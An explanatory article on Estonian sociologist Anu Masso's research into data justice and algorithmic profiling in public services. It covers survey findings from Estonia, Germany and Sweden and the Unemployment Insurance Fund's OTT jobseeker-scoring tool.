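# Anu Masso's research on data justice and algorithmic profiling in public services

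## What does Anu Masso study, and what is data justice?

Anu Masso is an Estonian sociologist who studies how states use data and algorithms, and how people judge that use. She works in the Ragnar Nurkse Department of Innovation and Governance at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech). Much of her research concerns public bodies such as border authorities, the police, employment offices and child welfare services. Throughout this work she is concerned with data justice, which means fairness in how institutions see, represent and treat people through the data they hold about them.

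Anu Masso's formal rank seems to be associate professor. Her entry in the Estonian research register, ETIS's *Anu Masso*, lists her as associate professor of big data in the social sciences. Her department's annual review, TalTech's *Instituudi 2025. aasta teadus- ja arendustegevuse ülevaade*, adds that the post is tenured. It also calls her "Prof." a few pages earlier, which seems to be a looser form of address. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Ass. Prof. Dr. Anu Masso*, a profile from her guest stay at that German media research institute in 2019–2020, she took degrees in sociology at Tartu and Tallinn and a doctorate in media and communication at Tartu, then worked on quantitative methods for migration research at ETH Zürich.

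Masso heads TalTech's research group on big data in the social sciences, also known as the DataLab. The group dates from 2018, according to her 2025 slides, *Critical Understanding of Predictive Policing*. Her most frequent collaborator on the welfare state is Anne Kaun of Södertörn University in Sweden. They worked together on a survey in Estonia, Germany and Sweden and wrote the book *The Data Welfare State* (2025). Masso and Tayfun Kasapoglu, a researcher in the group, have studied how Syrian refugees view algorithms that would allocate them a place to live. Maris Männiste wrote a doctoral thesis, *Big data imaginaries of data pioneers* (2022), under Masso and Andra Siibak, and later joined Masso and Stefano Calzati in a study of data professionals.

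### Datafication, automated decisions and profiling

Datafication means turning people's lives and their dealings with institutions into data that someone can store, compare and act on. Masso writes in *Mida tähendab olla kirjaoskaja tehisaru ajastul?* (2026), an essay on literacy in the age of AI for the Estonian cultural weekly Sirp, that an ever larger part of human activity and social processes becomes data. In *Technological Innovations and Protection of Personal Data*, Nisu and Niidas (2020) use the check on a passenger's right to travel as a simple example of data processing. A conductor who glances at a paper bus ticket keeps no record, but a card reader can store the stop, the time and the card number. From a year of such records, an analyst could probably work out where the passenger lives and works.

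Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make or prepare a decision that an official used to make alone. In Estonia, some social benefits are now paid into people's bank accounts automatically. *Mugavuse ja vabaduse vahetuskaup ehk Miks Eesti nähtamatu e-riik mind murelikuks teeb?* (Sirp, 2026) describes enjoying this convenience but growing worried while writing a master's thesis on a state that acts before its citizens ask. The government plans for contact with the state to be "invisible" by 2030, with services running in the background. None of this requires machine learning. An older administrative system, which applies rules that a person has written out in full, can determine whether someone gets money, and so can a learning system, which adjusts its own parameters as data come in.

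Algorithmic profiling is the automated processing of personal data to estimate something about a person. Masso's slides illustrate it with a story in which two police officers visit a man called Jüri. They explain that a pilot project is using new tools to analyse people's data and find those with a high likelihood of committing a crime. Jüri is one of 134 people on the resulting list, and the officers ask whether they can help.

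The software in the story produces a list, and officers choose what to do about it. OTT, a tool used by Estonia's Unemployment Insurance Fund, likewise estimates jobseekers' prospects. An automatic benefit payment is different because the system pays or withholds the money without anyone looking at the case. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation partly reflects this distinction by restricting decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In practice the distinction is less clear. An official with forty cases a day and no view of the reasons behind a score will seldom overrule it, so the score largely determines the outcome.

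### Where the idea of data justice comes from

Linnet Taylor, who works on data ethics and law at Tilburg University, gave data justice its best-known form in *What is data justice?* (2017). She argues that a society that runs on data needs an idea of data justice, just as a society needs an idea of justice before it can establish the rule of law. She defines data justice as fairness in how the digital data that people produce make them visible, represent them and affect their treatment. Her concept has three pillars.

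Visibility covers both being seen and staying unseen. People can suffer from too little visibility, as when someone misses an automatic state benefit because no register records their circumstances, or from too much, as when the police can reconstruct their movements. Taylor writes the word as "(in)visibility" because a just arrangement has to provide for people in both situations.

Engagement with technology, or "(dis)engagement", concerns the terms on which people take part. Data Smart Schools' *What is 'data justice'?* (2019), an academic blog post, quotes Taylor on the need to opt out of data collection or processing and to remain autonomous in relation to technologies that produce data. Opting out has little value if people can only do it by giving up the service.

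Non-discrimination, the remaining pillar, also has two parts: protection from discrimination that works through data, and the means to challenge it. People cannot contest a profile they do not know exists, however good the anti-discrimination law may be. Taylor argues that awareness of such discrimination, and mechanisms against it, have not kept pace with the technology.

The pillars combine freedoms from interference with positive entitlements, which Taylor intends as a challenge to current data protection law. She also rejects the growing assumption that being visible through our data is part of the modern social contract.

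According to *Data justice*, a concept article in Internet Policy Review, researchers at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab start instead from the premise that developments in data cannot be considered separately from social justice. Arne Hintz and colleagues, whom Data Smart Schools quotes, want to place datafication in the context of the interests that drive it and the social and economic organisation that makes it possible. Before considering individual rights, someone taking this view would first ask why the state builds a risk score for benefit claimants and none for, say, tax advisers, and who gains from the contract. Even a claimant with excellent rights of access and appeal would still be living under a system whose target somebody else chose.

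How far the two approaches conflict depends on what one expects rights to achieve. Taylor's pillars address many of the Lab's concerns if people can really refuse and contest, but if their unequal position stops them from refusing, that position has to change first. The Internet Policy Review article draws on the philosopher Nancy Fraser's point that theories of justice seldom share a common grammar, because they differ over what justice concerns, whom it covers and what procedure people should use to settle it. Data justice has the same problem. The number of pillars also varies, and *Data Justice in Practice*, a guide for policymakers from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), has six.

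### Lawful, accurate and still open to objection

Jüri's case helps to separate data justice from data protection and privacy. Suppose that parliament has given the police a clear power to combine the registers, that the data are secure and correct, and that officers use them only for the stated purpose. A data protection lawyer may then find little to fault, and better privacy technology would not change the case much. According to the Estonian Human Development Report (2026), privacy-enhancing technologies safeguard privacy but do not make an unethical decision ethical.

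Suppose further that the tool is fair in a statistical sense. One common test compares false alarms across groups. If F = 1 means that the tool flags a person, Y = 0 that the person would not offend, and A is the group the person belongs to, the test requires

P(F = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, A = b).

If the tool wrongly flags 20 of every 1,000 harmless people in group a, it should wrongly flag 20 of every 1,000 harmless people in group b. Another test, calibration, requires a given score to correspond to the same actual rate of offending in every group. When the groups offend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot pass both tests, so somebody has to choose between them. Suppose Jüri's tool passes whichever test the reader prefers.

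Even if the rate of false alarms is equal across groups, Jüri can still object that the police see him as a probable offender when he hasn't done anything. He had no way to keep out of the registers, and he can't clear himself by denying an act, because the police have only a probability that he will commit one. Equal rates mean that other groups bear the same burden, but they don't explain why anyone should bear it. The Data Justice Lab's question about targets also remains, since making a list of likely burglars involves choosing which crimes to predict.

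Masso's slides continue the story from the citizen's side. After the officers leave, Jüri lives in constant stress over the crime he might commit. That evening he breaks a shop window, fills his pockets with sweets and waits for the police, relieved that it is over. An evaluator who checked the tool's predictions against later arrests would count the one about Jüri as correct. The story is fiction and can't show how often a warning causes the offence, but it shows why checking a prediction's accuracy afterwards cannot settle whether the visit was justified.

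### Masso's version, and a study of border forms

By 2020, Masso was writing about data justice for Estonian newspaper readers. TalTech's bibliography lists her article "Mis on andmeõiglus?" ("What is data justice?") in the daily Postimees of 14 November that year. Her 2026 essay in Sirp is about literacy, but in it she raises related questions about where data come from, whom they represent, who is missing from them, and what conclusions, if any, they can support. She also observes that datafication changes people's position, since they used to be users of information but now also produce data, have data collected about them, and increasingly make decisions based on data.

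Taylor's pillars mostly describe what a person should be able to claim, while Masso's questions are for whoever handles the data. Her example is a local government official who uses a residents' survey to understand a specific problem. An official who never asks which residents didn't respond can do an injustice without breaking any rule. This emphasis risks making fairness depend on the skill of individuals when the registers and targets come from higher up.

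The passenger locator forms used during the pandemic affected nearly every traveller. They asked people where they had been and where they would stay, so that health authorities could trace them after an exposure. In *What if AI-powered passenger locator forms could help stop the spread*, a note for the European Parliament's foresight service, Kritikos (2020) suggested that the forms could also support targeted testing and help member states assess the risk of arrivals. Estonia required its own form until 1 March 2022, Mark Taylor (2022) reported in *Passenger locator form no longer required to enter Estonia*.

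Greece went furthest, with a reinforcement learning system called EVA, which adjusted its choices based on their results. According to *Who Needs a Covid Test?*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, EVA used the forms to group travellers by age, sex, country of origin and region, and estimated each group's risk of infection. It then gave each border point a list of visitors to test. Results came back after 48 hours, and the system updated its estimates daily.

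Tests were scarce and had two uses, finding infected people now and learning which groups to look at next. If 200 tests of travellers from one region had found four infections, a rate of 2 per cent, and three tests of travellers from another had found none, a rule that followed the highest known rate would send every test to the first region. Yet even if a quarter of the travellers from the second region carried the virus, all three tests would come back negative about 42 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). EVA therefore weighed estimated risk against uncertainty and kept some tests for groups it had little information about. It found between 1.25 and 1.45 times as many infected travellers as testing by country of origin alone would have.

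That is a real gain for public health, but it had a drawback that the infection count doesn't measure. A traveller could end up on the list because of the record of other people of the same age and origin, or because the authorities knew too little about such people, and neither reason has anything to do with the traveller's own conduct. Where the form is a condition of entry, people who object to the analysis can avoid it only by not travelling, so the consent of those who fill it in is weak.

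For *The datafication of travel in SARS-CoV-2 times* (2022), Masso and Olga Reili held qualitative interviews with graduates in Estonia, including ethnic Estonians. The article lists data justice among its keywords. It explores attitudes to the new border rules and to handing over additional personal data, as well as what travellers imagined an algorithm might be doing with the forms. Researchers call such ideas "imaginaries". These matter here because hardly any travellers could inspect EVA, so they had to guess how it worked when deciding whether to trust or refuse it. Masso and Reili worried mainly about privacy and informed consent in the transfer of data.

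The choice of graduates limits how widely the study's findings apply, because people with less education or less ease with digital forms may have had quite different problems at the border. Interviews can reveal the reasons behind an attitude but not how common it is in a population. Masso and Kaun's survey is better suited to measuring that.

### Why the group both counts and criticises

The DataLab combines computational social science, which finds patterns in large datasets, with critical data studies, which examines how the data were produced and whom they serve. TalTech's review mentions the group's use of mobile phone records, everyday mobility data, gamified surveys and visual narrative interviews. The group has also set up an eye-tracking laboratory with the School of Business and Governance for experiments on the social effects of data technologies.

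Measurement and criticism are more useful together because each has limits on its own. Masso has used phone data with geographers to study how ethnic segregation relates to the places people visit in daily life, which interviewers could not observe at that scale. But phone records cover only people who carry a phone on the network studied, and they do not reveal whether someone avoids a district out of choice, fear or lack of money. Without measurement, a researcher can argue that a system burdens one group more than another but not say by how much. According to Leibniz-HBI's profile, by 2019 Masso was developing ways to estimate bias in large-scale data and studying data discrimination and algorithmic control.

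The group's methods also reached Estonian students through a handbook, *Kuidas mõista andmestunud maailma? Metodoloogiline teejuht* ("How to understand the datafied world? A methodological guide"), which Masso edited with Katrin Tiidenberg and Andra Siibak and Tallinn University Press published. The three editors also wrote its foreword, *Eessõna* (2020). Masso co-wrote chapters too, including one on managing change with data and another on discourse analysis (the close study of how people use language) in a datafied society.

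## What do people in Estonia, Germany and Sweden think of automated state decisions?

Kaun, Masso and colleagues surveyed 4,501 people about the use of algorithms and AI in public services: 1,500 in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden. The market research company Kantar Sifo ran the survey online between 18 October and 9 November 2021, among its panel members aged 18 to 75. The researchers had planned for 1,000 Estonian respondents but added 500 so that the sample would represent both Estonian and Russian speakers.

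The researchers chose the three countries to represent different welfare regimes, as they explain in *Automation scenarios* (2024), one of several papers from the survey. A welfare regime is a type of welfare state, classed by who is entitled to support and who provides it. In the best-known classification, published by the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen in 1990, Sweden represents the social-democratic type, with broad entitlements for all residents, and Germany the corporatist type, where many benefits depend on employment and contributions. Estonia had no place in this scheme, so the researchers added a post-socialist or "new democracy" type. They also expected Estonia and Sweden to be well ahead of Germany in digitalising the state.

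The response rate was 14.8 per cent in Estonia, 16 per cent in Germany and 16.4 per cent in Sweden, which is normal for online panels. People with higher education were overrepresented and older people underrepresented, so the results best describe digitally active people. An online panel mostly misses people who avoid the internet, and they may have the most trouble with automated public services.

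### Awareness, suitability and trust

Kaun, Masso and the media researcher Anders Olof Larsson published the first comparison, *Automating public administration*, online in 2023. It uses three indices, each an average of several answers.

- Awareness: three statements about people's rights when they provide data for automated decisions, from 1 (not aware) to 3 (very aware).
- Suitability: six items on whether automated decision-making suits settings such as state administration, municipal administration, school supervision and health care, from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree).
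- Trust: items on institutions such as the government, parliament, police and courts, from 1 (no trust at all) to 5 (complete trust).

Averaging makes sense only if the answers in an index tend to go together. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r, and roughly equal spread, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The three alphas were high, at .84, .86 and .91. For the awareness index, .84 implies an average correlation of about 0.64 between the three statements. But a high alpha doesn't establish what an index measures, and this one is about rights. Someone can know of a right to object to automated decisions without knowing that software has sorted their own application.

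According to Södertörn University's May 2023 press release on the results, people were generally unaware of their rights, and Estonians and Swedes were more positive about automation than Germans. The researchers suggested that differences in culture and in trust in authorities might explain the gap.

Some of the figures reached the Estonian public through the Foresight Centre, a think tank at the Estonian parliament. AM's *Raport* (2024), a news item on the centre's short report, gives average suitability scores of 2.5 in Estonia and 2.2 in both Sweden and Germany. The news item doesn't name the survey, but the countries and measures match.

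If these are scores on the index above, the average respondent leaned towards finding automation unsuitable even in Estonia, since the midpoint of a five-point scale is 3. The news item's headline was that Estonians support the use of AI in state services, but it would be more accurate to describe them as less opposed than Swedes and Germans.

The Swedish and German scores also round to the same figure, so they differ by less than 0.1. The difference could still be statistically significant. With samples of this size, a gap of 0.07 would be enough if individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 in both countries. But a difference that small would be little help in predicting how a Swede and a German would react to the same decision.

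AM reports Estonians' awareness of automated systems as 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the researchers asked about rights and used a three-point scale. On that scale, 1.6 lies between "not aware" and "somewhat aware", which is low, but not as low as 1.6 out of 5 would be.

### Which values people want AI to respect

Masso, Kaun and Colin van Noordt, who studies AI in government, used another part of the questionnaire for *Basic values in artificial intelligence*. There are many ethical guidelines for AI, but few researchers had asked citizens what they thought of the principles in them. The team listed 15 values, mostly taken from such guidelines: accountability, autonomy, diversity, efficiency, equality, explainability, interoperability, justice, monitoring, privacy, security, solidarity, sustainability, transparency and welfare. Respondents rated the importance of each value from 1 to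 5. Each came with a short explanation, such as "saving costs, time and similar resources" for efficiency.

Respondents rated security, accountability, privacy, equality, justice and transparency as the most important. They rated efficiency among the lowest, along with solidarity, diversity and interoperability. The low rating for efficiency is awkward for governments, which often justify AI projects by the savings. Monitoring, explained as the effective control of human behaviour, came last and divided respondents most. The team suspected that some people thought of the state watching citizens and others of somebody watching the officials who use AI.

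Fifteen separate ratings are hard to compare, so the team applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many answers. If people who rate privacy highly also tend to rate security and autonomy highly, one general concern may lie behind all three ratings. In simplified form, the method treats a person's standardised rating z of value j as

z_j = λ_j1 F_1 + λ_j2 F_2 + … + e_j,

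where each F is the person's score on one dimension, each λ (a "loading") shows how closely the value follows that dimension, and e is whatever remains. The computer finds the loadings from the correlations. The researchers then name each dimension after the values that load on it, which takes some judgement.

They settled on four dimensions, which together account for 67 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

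| Dimension | Main values | Share of variation | Country pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of personal interests | privacy, accountability, security, explainability, autonomy | 28% | Estonia highest, then Sweden; Germany below average |
| Universal solidarity | monitoring, interoperability, solidarity, welfare | 17% | Estonia high; Sweden and Germany near or below average |
| Social diversity and sustainability | diversity, justice, equality, sustainability | 15% | No significant difference |
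| Efficiency | efficiency alone | 7% | Estonia high; Sweden and Germany near or below average |

People with higher education put more weight on protection and efficiency, the oldest group (59 to 75) on protection, and women on diversity and sustainability. Counterintuitively, respondents who cared most about protecting personal interests were more willing to see automation in social care and policing, while those who valued efficiency most were less willing. Perhaps people who think hard about safeguards also assume that the state will provide them, but this can't be confirmed from the survey.

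Estonians rated nearly everything higher, averaging 4.17 across all the values, against 3.97 in Sweden and 3.73 in Germany. To explain this, the team points to the role of digital technology in Estonia's national image and to Germany's long public debate about what the state may do with personal data. People in some countries also give high ratings more readily, which could have raised Estonian scores for privacy and monitoring alike. Researchers using Shalom Schwartz's human values survey, on which this rating scale is partly based, often subtract each person's average rating to correct for this habit. The countries did not differ on diversity and sustainability, which is some evidence that the habit isn't the whole explanation, since it should have raised Estonian scores there too.

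The table's four dimensions are also not firmly established. A common rule is to keep a dimension only if its eigenvalue, the amount of variation it captures, is at least 1, the amount for one average item. The third and fourth dimensions fell just short, at 0.94 and 0.91. The team kept them because the four together explained more of the variation and were easier to interpret. When the team analysed each country separately, the same rule gave two dimensions for Germany, three for Estonia and four for Sweden. Germans and Swedes may therefore group these values differently, so their scores for "universal solidarity" may not measure quite the same thing.

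### Advocates of efficiency and informed sceptics

In *The Data Welfare State*, Kaun and Masso sort respondents into types because country averages can hide large disagreements. According to Assem Hemmat's *Book review* (2025), the typology draws on awareness, trust, perceived risk, suitability and values, and includes "advocates of efficiency" and "informed sceptics".

Masso seems to describe two groups in Estonia. The first, half of residents, expects automation to save time and money, trusts institutions and sees little risk. The second, nearly 30 per cent, knows its data rights well and has little trust in state bodies. About a third of respondents could not or would not choose. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so they can't all be parts of one whole and are best treated as rough.

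The sceptics combine good knowledge of their rights with distrust of the state. A survey can't show which came first. People may lose trust as they learn more, or they may read up on their rights because they already distrust the state. Officials often hope that people will warm to automated decisions once they understand them better, but in either case, a campaign that taught people their rights could leave the state with more objections to answer.

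### Is it the welfare regime?

Estonia was the most favourable of the three countries, by a clear margin over Sweden on the suitability scores. This is not what a link between welfare regime and attitudes would suggest. *Automation scenarios* reports from earlier research that people who embrace technological change often also support welfare measures such as unemployment insurance. A strong welfare state might therefore make people more relaxed about new technology, in which case Sweden should be the most favourable, because it has the most extensive welfare state of the three.

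Any explanation of this kind is hard to test with only three countries. Estonia differs from Germany in its welfare regime, but also in its size, its Soviet past, its digital services and its privacy debates. Any of these differences could produce the same ranking, and having 4,501 respondents doesn't help, because a comparison between countries has a sample size of three. Assem Hemmat objects more fundamentally to Esping-Andersen's typology, which he thinks risks romanticising the welfare state as it was before data systems. He also reads the book as claiming that these three countries can represent the world, which he doubts.

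The ranking isn't stable across topics either, since Germans were the most positive of the three about software that sorts jobseekers.

Trust has better support as an explanation, at least for differences between individuals. *Humans vs. AI* (2023), based on a separate survey of 6,643 people in ten European countries, confirmed that trust and political attitudes generally influence how people see AI, especially in the media. If trust has a large influence, the Estonian results may be out of date. According to the OECD (2024), 38 per cent of Estonians had high or moderately high trust in their national government in 2023, down 9 percentage points from 2021, when Kantar Sifo questioned the panels. The fieldwork also predates ChatGPT, which most respondents would now think of when they hear "artificial intelligence". Nobody has repeated the full survey since, so it is unclear whether Estonians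 are still the most favourable.

### Tax, citizenship and income support

*Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?* (Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk, 2025) uses a newer Swedish survey with a stronger sample. The SOM Institute at Gothenburg University posted questionnaires to 3,750 randomly selected residents aged 16 to 90, and 1,801 replied between September and December 2024, a response rate of 50 per cent. When asked whether they knew that computers make some public decisions, 76.9 per cent said no.

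The questionnaire then took three kinds of decision separately. The figures below are the shares who agreed totally or to some extent.

| Statement about decisions by computers | Tax declaration | Citizenship | Income support |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are appropriate | 76.6% | 24.7% | 28.6% |
| They are more legally secure | 72.4% | 36.3% | 45.9% |
| They are more impartial | 79.3% | 64.6% | 66.8% |
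| They take less account of people's situation | 74.7% | 75.7% | 74.6% |
| They are less transparent | 70.5% | 71.2% | 69.0% |

About three times as many people support automating tax decisions as citizenship decisions, yet they expect almost the same losses from both. Three-quarters think a computer will take less account of their situation, whichever decision it makes. They seem not to mind this much for a tax declaration, where employers and registers have already supplied most of the figures. Income support is different because Swedish law requires a caseworker to judge each applicant's circumstances. Most respondents also think computers would be more impartial about income support, but most still oppose using them to decide it.

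Familiarity could explain part of the contrast. Nearly every adult in Sweden files a tax declaration, and trust in the Tax Agency is fairly high, whereas few people ever apply for citizenship. Sundberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the answers come from experience or from a general idea of how society works.

These results show that an average across settings can hide differences between them. Someone who gives automated decisions 4 out of 5 for tax, 1 for citizenship and 2 for income support averages 2.3, the same as someone with a vague dislike of automation everywhere. The first person has a definite view about where software belongs, but an index like the one in *Automating public administration* gives both people the same score. The surveys are too different to show a trend, since the SOM questions used the word "computers" and covered different decisions.

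### Trust before or after the decision

Masso's 2023 opinion piece for the Estonian public broadcaster ERR is listed in TalTech's bibliography as "automatiseeritud otsustamine kui usalduse loomise allikas", or automated decision-making as a source of building trust. Most of this research instead treats trust as something people bring to an automated decision. If trust can also come from the decisions themselves, a state with little of it need not wait for more before automating, but it has to give people good experiences to judge by. Tea Danilov, who heads the Foresight Centre, told AM that Estonian support is an advance that the state has yet to earn. In her view, people must be able to understand automated decisions and influence them, for example by explaining their case or contesting the outcome. Kaun and her colleagues likewise want citizens to have a say in how the systems work.

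Citizens need some knowledge for this, which is the subject of Masso's 2026 essay in Sirp. With the doctoral student Jevgenia Polomoshnov and the postdoctoral researcher Kateryna Lobanova, she analysed 25 central studies of digital, data and AI literacy, about 960 pages. She takes seriously the historian Harvey Graff's complaint that people now call almost any new set of skills a "literacy", but argues that AI literacy is more than a new label. It builds on digital and data literacy and adds its own demands, including knowing which algorithms are in use, roughly how they work and what social and legal consequences they may have. Masso also wants people to notice how dealing with the technology shapes their own thinking and actions.

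By this standard, the three-quarters of Swedes who didn't know that computers make public decisions don't meet even the first requirement. It would be unfair to blame only them. Masso stresses that literacy is a social practice as well as an individual ability, and depends on the institutions people deal with. For example, a claimant is unlikely to learn which algorithm handled her application if the agency's letter doesn't mention one.

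## How does Estonia profile unemployed jobseekers, and do people accept it?

Since October 2020, counsellors in every office of Estonia's Unemployment Insurance Fund have been able to use OTT, a machine-learning tool that estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding work. The name is short for *otsustustugi*, "decision support". The Fund developed it with the University of Tartu and the software company Nortal. OTT influences how often and by what means a counsellor contacts a jobseeker. It is separate from the Fund's automated benefit decisions.

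Some newly unemployed people soon find a job whatever the Fund does, and others need a lot of help. Counsellors have little time to find out which is which. Leinuste (2021), a staff trainer at the Fund, reports in *Decision support tool „OTT“ for employment counsellors in the Estonian PES* that counsellors handling ordinary cases had 220 to 320 clients and about 20 minutes for each, while those working with disabled jobseekers had 80 to 100 clients and about 40 minutes for each. Before OTT, counsellors weighed roughly 45 indicators by hand, from work history to health and the local job market, according to *OTT2* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

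### From five years of records to two percentages

OTT draws on the Fund's own records, other public registers and the jobseeker's application. Estonia's Chancellor of Justice (Õiguskantsler), an independent official who checks whether public bodies respect people's rights, examined the tool in 2024. The resulting letter to the Fund, *Prognoosimudeli OTT kasutamine Eesti Töötukassa töös* (2025), cites place of residence, release from prison, care responsibilities, and computer and language skills as examples of what the application supplies. OTT also uses labour market figures, such as the number of local vacancies that match the jobs a person wants, according to Turnbull (2022), whose master's thesis on AI in Estonia's employment services Masso co-supervised.

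The model learned from five years of records, covering about 250,000 periods of unemployment. It is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts past jobseekers into small groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is over 50 and whether they have been unemployed before. The trees differ because the computer builds each one from a different random part of the data. For a new jobseeker with data x, the estimate is the average over all B trees,

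p(x) = [p_1(x) + p_2(x) + … + p_B(x)] / B,

where p_b(x) is the share of people who found work in the group where tree b places the newcomer. With three trees and shares of 30, 35 and 43 per cent, the estimate would be 36 per cent. A real forest usually has hundreds of trees.

The counsellor sees two probabilities for a jobseeker. In a sample profile from Leinuste, these are a 36 per cent chance of moving into work, which OTT labels "very low", and an 18 per cent chance of returning to unemployment. The second figure matters for people such as seasonal workers, who may find jobs easily but lose them every autumn.

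OTT also lists the ten factors that most affect its estimate of the person's prospects. They reflect patterns in past data and aren't necessarily causes. For example, if the list includes place of residence, moving might not improve the person's prospects.

The counsellor then decides what to do, for example whether to meet the person face to face or phone them, and how often. Counsellors must also give feedback on each estimate by the 65th day of registration.

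Sources differ on when OTT produces its estimate. According to the OECD, it made a single assessment at registration, but the Chancellor's letter gives the 35th day. The Fund may have changed the timing, or the sources may describe different steps. An estimate at registration could shape a counsellor's first meeting with the jobseeker, but by day 35 the counsellor has probably held that meeting and formed an opinion.

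They also disagree about whether OTT uses health data. Turnbull, citing Nortal, lists health restrictions among the inputs. The Chancellor found that OTT uses no special-category data, the GDPR's term for sensitive information such as health and ethnic origin. Jobseekers often mention their health during counselling, and the counsellor can take it into account, but it doesn't go into the model.

### OTT2 and the end of compulsory counselling for some

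OTT2, the successor, updates its estimate when a jobseeker's situation changes, for instance when they complete a training course or miss an assigned activity. The model itself changes only when the Fund retrains it, which happens periodically. OTT2 also shows counsellors how the main factors behind an estimate have changed over time.

In a pilot from April 2026, the roughly 20 per cent of newly registered jobseekers whom OTT2 rates as lowest-risk no longer have to attend counselling, so that counsellors can spend more time with people at higher risk. No results seem to be public yet. The OECD says that shortening unemployment by one day would save around 3.8 per cent of annual expenditure, which looks too high. If spending is proportional to the number of days, that figure implies that people are unemployed for only about 26 days on average.

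A bill would remove the monthly counselling requirement for people on the Fund's register, according to Daily Baltic's *Unemployed people may no longer need monthly counselling* (2026). Young people at high risk of unemployment would instead get counselling four times a month, and the Fund wants the same for people with reduced work capacity. The bill was due for its first reading on 30 September 2026, with the changes planned for January 2027. The news report doesn't mention OTT2, so it is unclear whether the tool would help choose who gets intensive counselling.

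More counselling can also be a burden. Under the bill, a first violation would no longer stop someone's benefit, but a third would end their registration and payments. If missed meetings count as violations, someone with four meetings a month has four times as many chances to commit one as someone with a single meeting.

### What 95 per cent accuracy leaves open

The OECD reports an accuracy of over 95 per cent for OTT and expects more than 98 per cent for OTT2, which the pilot is meant to test. In another master's thesis, *Applicability of AI-enabled Solutions in Public Employment Services*, Nõmmik (2023) puts the average accuracy of such tools at around 70 per cent. The gap is so large that the figures may measure different things.

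Accuracy is the share of all predictions that turn out to be right. It can be high simply because the outcome is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 jobseekers will stay unemployed long-term. A model that flags nobody is wrong about those 100 and right about the other 900, so it is 90 per cent accurate and completely useless. Two models that are both 95 per cent accurate can also differ a great deal:

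| Invented model | Long-term unemployed it flags | Long-term unemployed it misses | Others it flags wrongly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Cautious | 50 | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Eager | 90 | 10 | 40 | 95% |

The model that flags fewer jobseekers misses half of those who need help, while the model that flags more finds nearly all of them but also leads counsellors to spend time on 40 people who would have managed alone.

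The most important figure for the pilot is the number of mistakes among the people excused from counselling, who in the example are the 200 with the lowest estimated risk. A model that is 98 per cent accurate misjudges 20 of the 1,000 people, and in the worst case all 20 are in this group. Ten per cent of the excused people would then stay unemployed long-term, the same share as among all 1,000, so the Fund could have done as well by choosing people at random. A reasonable model would probably do much better, but the accuracy figure alone can't rule out the worst case.

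An average can also hide differences between groups. Neither the OECD nor the Chancellor gives error rates by age, language or region. Leaving out sensitive data doesn't rule out such differences, because other inputs can stand in for it. Skill in Estonian, for example, is closely tied to whether someone belongs to the Russian-speaking minority. If the model more often underestimates Russian speakers' prospects, counsellors may steer them towards help they don't need. More of them could miss out on counselling they need if the model overestimates their prospects.

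### What the public thinks of sorting jobseekers

Masso's evidence on whether people accept such tools comes from the survey of the general public in Estonia, Germany and Sweden. For *Automation scenarios*, Kaun, Larsson and Masso gave respondents three short stories about automated decisions. The stories were not set in any particular country, and their error rates were made up.

In the jobseeker story, an official chooses a training programme for a jobseeker after one face-to-face meeting that includes a 20-item questionnaire. The employment service is considering automating this step. Jobseekers would fill in the questionnaire at home, software would score their answers, and the score would determine their training "without them ever meeting a civil servant".

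In the second story, a municipality calculates the probability that a child will come to harm in the family, using the parents' education and income, any history of harmful behaviour or drug abuse, and the crime rate in the area. If the risk score is high, social services interview the parents. The story states that the predictions are 75 per cent accurate, which means that in 25 of 100 cases the system either wrongly accuses a family or misses a child who is being harmed.

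In the third, the police use facial recognition and data on online activity to find criminals before they act. The predictions are only 50 per cent accurate. The software matches a man with no criminal record to the criminal database, and the police stop him in his neighbourhood, arrest him and question him for several hours before letting him go.

After each story, respondents rated three statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 4 (completely agree). For jobseekers, the statements were about whether the system was efficient, objective and just. The team reversed the scores for the negative statement and averaged the three. A higher score means a more positive attitude, and the midpoint is 2.5.

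| Scenario | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting jobseekers | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Child welfare risk scores | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

Of the three nations, Estonians were the most favourable towards automation in general but liked the jobseeker scenario least. All the gaps between countries on that scenario are statistically significant but small, as country accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the answers (effect size .03).

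The differences between scenarios are larger. The jobseeker scenario got the lowest score in every country, even though the team considers it less invasive and its story was the only one without an error rate. Respondents knew that the police software was wrong half the time, and still rated it higher. The most likely reason is that the jobseeker software replaces the only meeting with an official, whereas a high risk score in the child welfare story brings a social worker to talk to the parents. The comparison is rough, because the statements differed between scenarios.

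The team explains the German result through the country's welfare regime. It assumes that Germans expect automation to be used more for control than for care, and so prefer it where the stakes are lower. But Germans also rated the jobseeker scenario below the other two, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for lower-stakes uses.

### Who is more sceptical

The researchers then used multiple regression to find out which people were more positive within each country. For each scenario, the model has the form

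score = b_0 + b_1·gender + b_2·age + b_3·education + b_4·awareness + b_5·suitability + b_6·trust + e.

Each b is the change in the score for one more unit of that characteristic among people who are alike in the other five, and e is the part of the score the model doesn't explain. Awareness, suitability and trust are the three indices from the survey's first paper. For the jobseeker scenario, the six characteristics together explained 28 per cent of the variation in Estonia, 23 per cent in Sweden and 14 per cent in Germany.

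Older people were more positive about sorting jobseekers in all three countries, and people with more education were more sceptical. Gender and awareness of data rights made no significant difference. People who found automation suitable in general were also positive about using it to sort jobseekers.

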